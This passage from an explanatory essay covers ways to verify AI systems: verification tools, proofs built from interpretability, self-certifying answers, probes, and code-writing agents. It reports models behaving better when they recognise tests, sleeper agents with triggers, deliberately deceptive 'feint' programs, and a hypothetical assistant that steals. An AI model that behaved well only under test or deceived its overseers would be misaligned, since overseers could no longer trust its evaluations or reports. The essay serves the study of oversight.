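A tool's claim to have proved a property is reliable only if the tool is. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the small vision transformers, while the winner proved only 123. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so there is some reason to doubt this claim. But the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample,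 and the designers of the vision transformer benchmark had already removed the images for which counterexamples were easy to find, so a false claim could go unnoticed.

With proof-carrying code, Alice would need to trust only a small proof checker. Here she has to trust the whole verification tool, which matters more as AI systems begin to write such tools. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 questions without an incorrect answer, but its users can't check its proofs the way Lean's kernel can check a proof from any author. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the contest.

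Rounding creates another gap between the network that a tool checks and the one that Bobble runs. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds every result, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. A proof about the exact network may not hold for the rounded one when an output is very close to the limit.

### Proofs built from an explanation

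Most verification tools work without an explanation of how a network does its job. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), starts from such an explanation. Mechanistic interpretability means studying a network's weights and internal signals to try to work out what algorithm it has learned.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so trying them all is feasible. The researchers found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they give the number one below it, and copy whatever they attend to, so they usually return the largest number.

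They then turned this explanation into proofs that the networks are accurate. Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation on a particular network's weights. The theorem shows that for any network of this design, the calculated value is never higher than the true accuracy.

One proof requires checking only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, these sequences also end in 12 and have 40 as their largest number, with either 5 or 9 as the only other number, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. Because attention mixes the contributions of the different numbers, a network that is right on all these simpler sequences must be right on the original too. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

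| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less work than checking every case and loses fewer than five percentage points. The shortest proofs depend heavily on understanding the network. Without one technique that relies on some of the network's parts barely varying, the 70.2% falls to 34.9%.

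A guarantee of average accuracy doesn't rule out rare but serious failures. A network that is provably right on 95.3% of inputs could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of them, and the proof doesn't identify which. An assistant that steals on one request in a million could have an excellent accuracy bound. The method can also handle other measures, but someone has to define them precisely, which is difficult for one like "acts in Alice's interest".

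Later work applied the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine permutations and shows that a better explanation gives both a shorter proof and a tighter guarantee. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that learn to add as on a clock face. It explains a layer that earlier researchers had left unexplained and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

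The main obstacle to verifying larger networks is that small errors compound. Suppose the explanation of each layer is off by 0.01, and each layer can double any error it receives. After 20 layers, the worst-case error is 0.01 × (2²⁰ − 1), or more than 10,000. The actual errors may mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can explain why they cancel.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the search for explanations. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the original network's internal signals across many layers at once as combinations of a few recurring patterns, called features. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof by bounding the error one layer at a time, much as in the calculation above. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. In a language model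 with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the largest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. The training changes only the crosscoder, so the language model's outputs stay exactly the same.

The resulting proofs give a meaningful guarantee for some individual layers, but not for the whole model. Two years after the work on four-number inputs, this kind of proof still can't cover even a language model that writes simple stories.

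Verification tools and explanations can also be combined. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour, and they usually test this on examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verification tools to find circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Alice could study such a circuit and know that her conclusions apply to the network within that region. The decision trees described earlier don't provide this guarantee, because their designers measure agreement only on recorded situations.

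### Answers that come with a proof

Alice may not need to know a network's whole policy if it can prove each answer as it gives it. Suppose she asks for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and the network returns 21 along with the numbers −3 and 7. She can check that 21 divides both numbers, and that

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side, so it must divide 21. This means no common divisor can be larger than 21, and Alice knows the answer is right without knowing how the network found it. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small transformer to give proofs of this kind. The language models that wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code did something similar on a much larger scale.

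If the check is sound, no input can make Alice accept a wrong answer. This is the same wrapper, with a proof checker as its test. She can only estimate from examples how often the network will produce an acceptable proof, and that rate may drop when the questions change.

The method works when a right answer is much easier to check than to find. The assistant could prove that an order is under $5,000 or that a tax calculation follows the published rules. It can't prove that a fund will do well, because nobody has a list of steps that would establish this. Even if it gave only true answers, it could still serve Bobble by choosing what to leave out.

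### Probes and written reasoning

Alice has to rely on evidence for anything she can't turn into a precise condition. One source is the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it handles an input. To build a probe, a researcher records activations on examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fits a simple formula that separates the activations by label. The formula can then score the activations for a new input.

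A probe can reveal things the output doesn't, such as that the network is handling an ordinary-looking request the way it handled dishonest examples. Reading the activations doesn't change the outputs. But the probe's score shows only that this input resembles one group of examples more than another. The probe may have learned to recognise the topic or wording instead of dishonesty, and it may be less accurate in new situations than on the examples.

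Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, and the assistant steals on one request in 10,000. Out of a million requests, it flags 9,999 honest ones and 95 of the 100 thefts, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are genuine. The probe could still help Alice by cutting the requests she has to investigate from a million to about 10,000, but it can't show her that the assistant never steals, because it misses five thefts.

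Measurements developed for proofs may also be useful as evidence. In early results, *Interactions between crosscoder features* finds significant interactions between features in "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. An overseer might therefore be able to use an unusual pattern of interactions as a warning sign of such a model, although the absence of that pattern wouldn't prove that a model was safe.

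Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Alice can read this text without special tools, and it sometimes states a plan. But the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer. A model could write a sensible argument for an index fund and buy it for some other reason. Bobble should also be careful about training the assistant to score well on such measures, because optimising against a probe can make the probe uninformative.

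### When the network recognises a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, where a model's written reasoning identifies the situation as a test, had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness changes behaviour, since models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they identified the situation as a test.

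Suppose a model recognises a share a of tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share m of all tests, its rate of misbehaviour in the tests it doesn't recognise is

m / (1 − a).

With m at 1% and a at 20.6%, the rate is about 1.3%, so an overseer who ignored the effect wouldn't be far wrong. If a were 90%, the rate would be 10%. If the model recognised every test, its deviations would be undetectable, like those that made testing useless in the program game, and repeated tests would neither screen nor discipline it.

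The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise tempting and harmless tests, although a convenient opportunity to steal may reveal that a scenario is a test. It also takes the value of *a* from what the model writes, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra reported reduced monitorability. If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will find it harder to tell which tests a model has recognised.

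### Letting the network write a program

Other AI systems have as much trouble reading a network as Alice does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that takes another network's weights as input. The first network would need an enormous input layer, which would make it harder for the other to read in turn. Many different lists of weights can also produce the same policy. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the outputs unchanged. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has 1000! equivalent versions, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and the exact-match program would fail to recognise almost all of them as equivalent.

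Lin and colleagues instead have a language model write a short program that acts for it. The model reads the other player's program and writes its own in response. It revises this program using the scores from trial games and any error messages, and then the other player does the same. In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, OpenAI's o4-mini model quickly found the best joint outcome. In a grid world where two agents must collect food together, the results were unstable, and some programs failed to run. The procedure keeps the best pair of programs it has found, so a late failure doesn't affect the final result.

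These programs are readable, but they have no access to each other's code when they play. The language model sees the opponent's code only while writing the program. This procedure would therefore lead to mutual defection in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but the games that Lin and colleagues chose have no such incentive to defect.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let programs read each other. The researchers first tested whether language models can understand such code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, so it was following the logic and not just recognising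 names like "tit for tat". These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. An overseer who used such a model to read code would still be relying on a prediction rather than a proof.

In the main experiment, two copies of the language model Kimi K2 played ten matches. Before each match, each copy saw its opponent's program from the previous match and wrote a new program of its own. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

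The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. By then the model had seen the opponent's last program and could adapt to it when writing its own next program, which had less need to read code. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and more like tit for tat. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, they mostly became more complex.

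Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful instructions spread, and found that readable code didn't reliably favour honesty. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable, depending on the starting mix.

Only the models told to deceive often wrote "feints", programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. Another language model classified the programs, so some of the labels may be wrong. Still, an overseer who skims a program and trusts its comments could be misled. A proof about what a program does doesn't depend on how the program looks, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't attempt any.

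### Does the program keep the network's behaviour?

A program that a network writes is a new policy, not a translation of the network's own. Both experiments measure how well the programs play, not whether they choose the actions the network would choose if it played directly. The decision trees at least imitate a network's recorded actions, whereas a language model's program is only meant to play well.

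This may not matter to Alice. Suppose the assistant writes a fifty-line trading program each morning, and Bobble allows only that program to place orders that day. Alice can verify the program before it runs and know the day's policy in full. She doesn't know what tomorrow's program will be, because the network's way of choosing programs is as opaque as before, but she doesn't need to know as long as she checks that each program is acceptable before it runs.

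Such a program is also written to be disclosed. A network that knows Alice will read the code has a reason to choose a policy she will accept, so the approach can satisfy the second reading of Bobble's question even though it fails the first. The models in the open-source games likewise knew that their opponent would see their code.

Replacing the network with a short program loses whatever the program can't do. A few dozen lines of code can rebalance a portfolio, but they can't interpret an email from Alice about her plans to buy a house. The program could call the network to interpret the email, but its behaviour would then depend on an unverified answer. Alice could limit this dependence by restricting the network to a few answers, such as "keep more cash" or "no change", and proving that the program follows her rule for each one. Allowing more answers preserves more of the network's behaviour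 but gives the proof more cases to cover.
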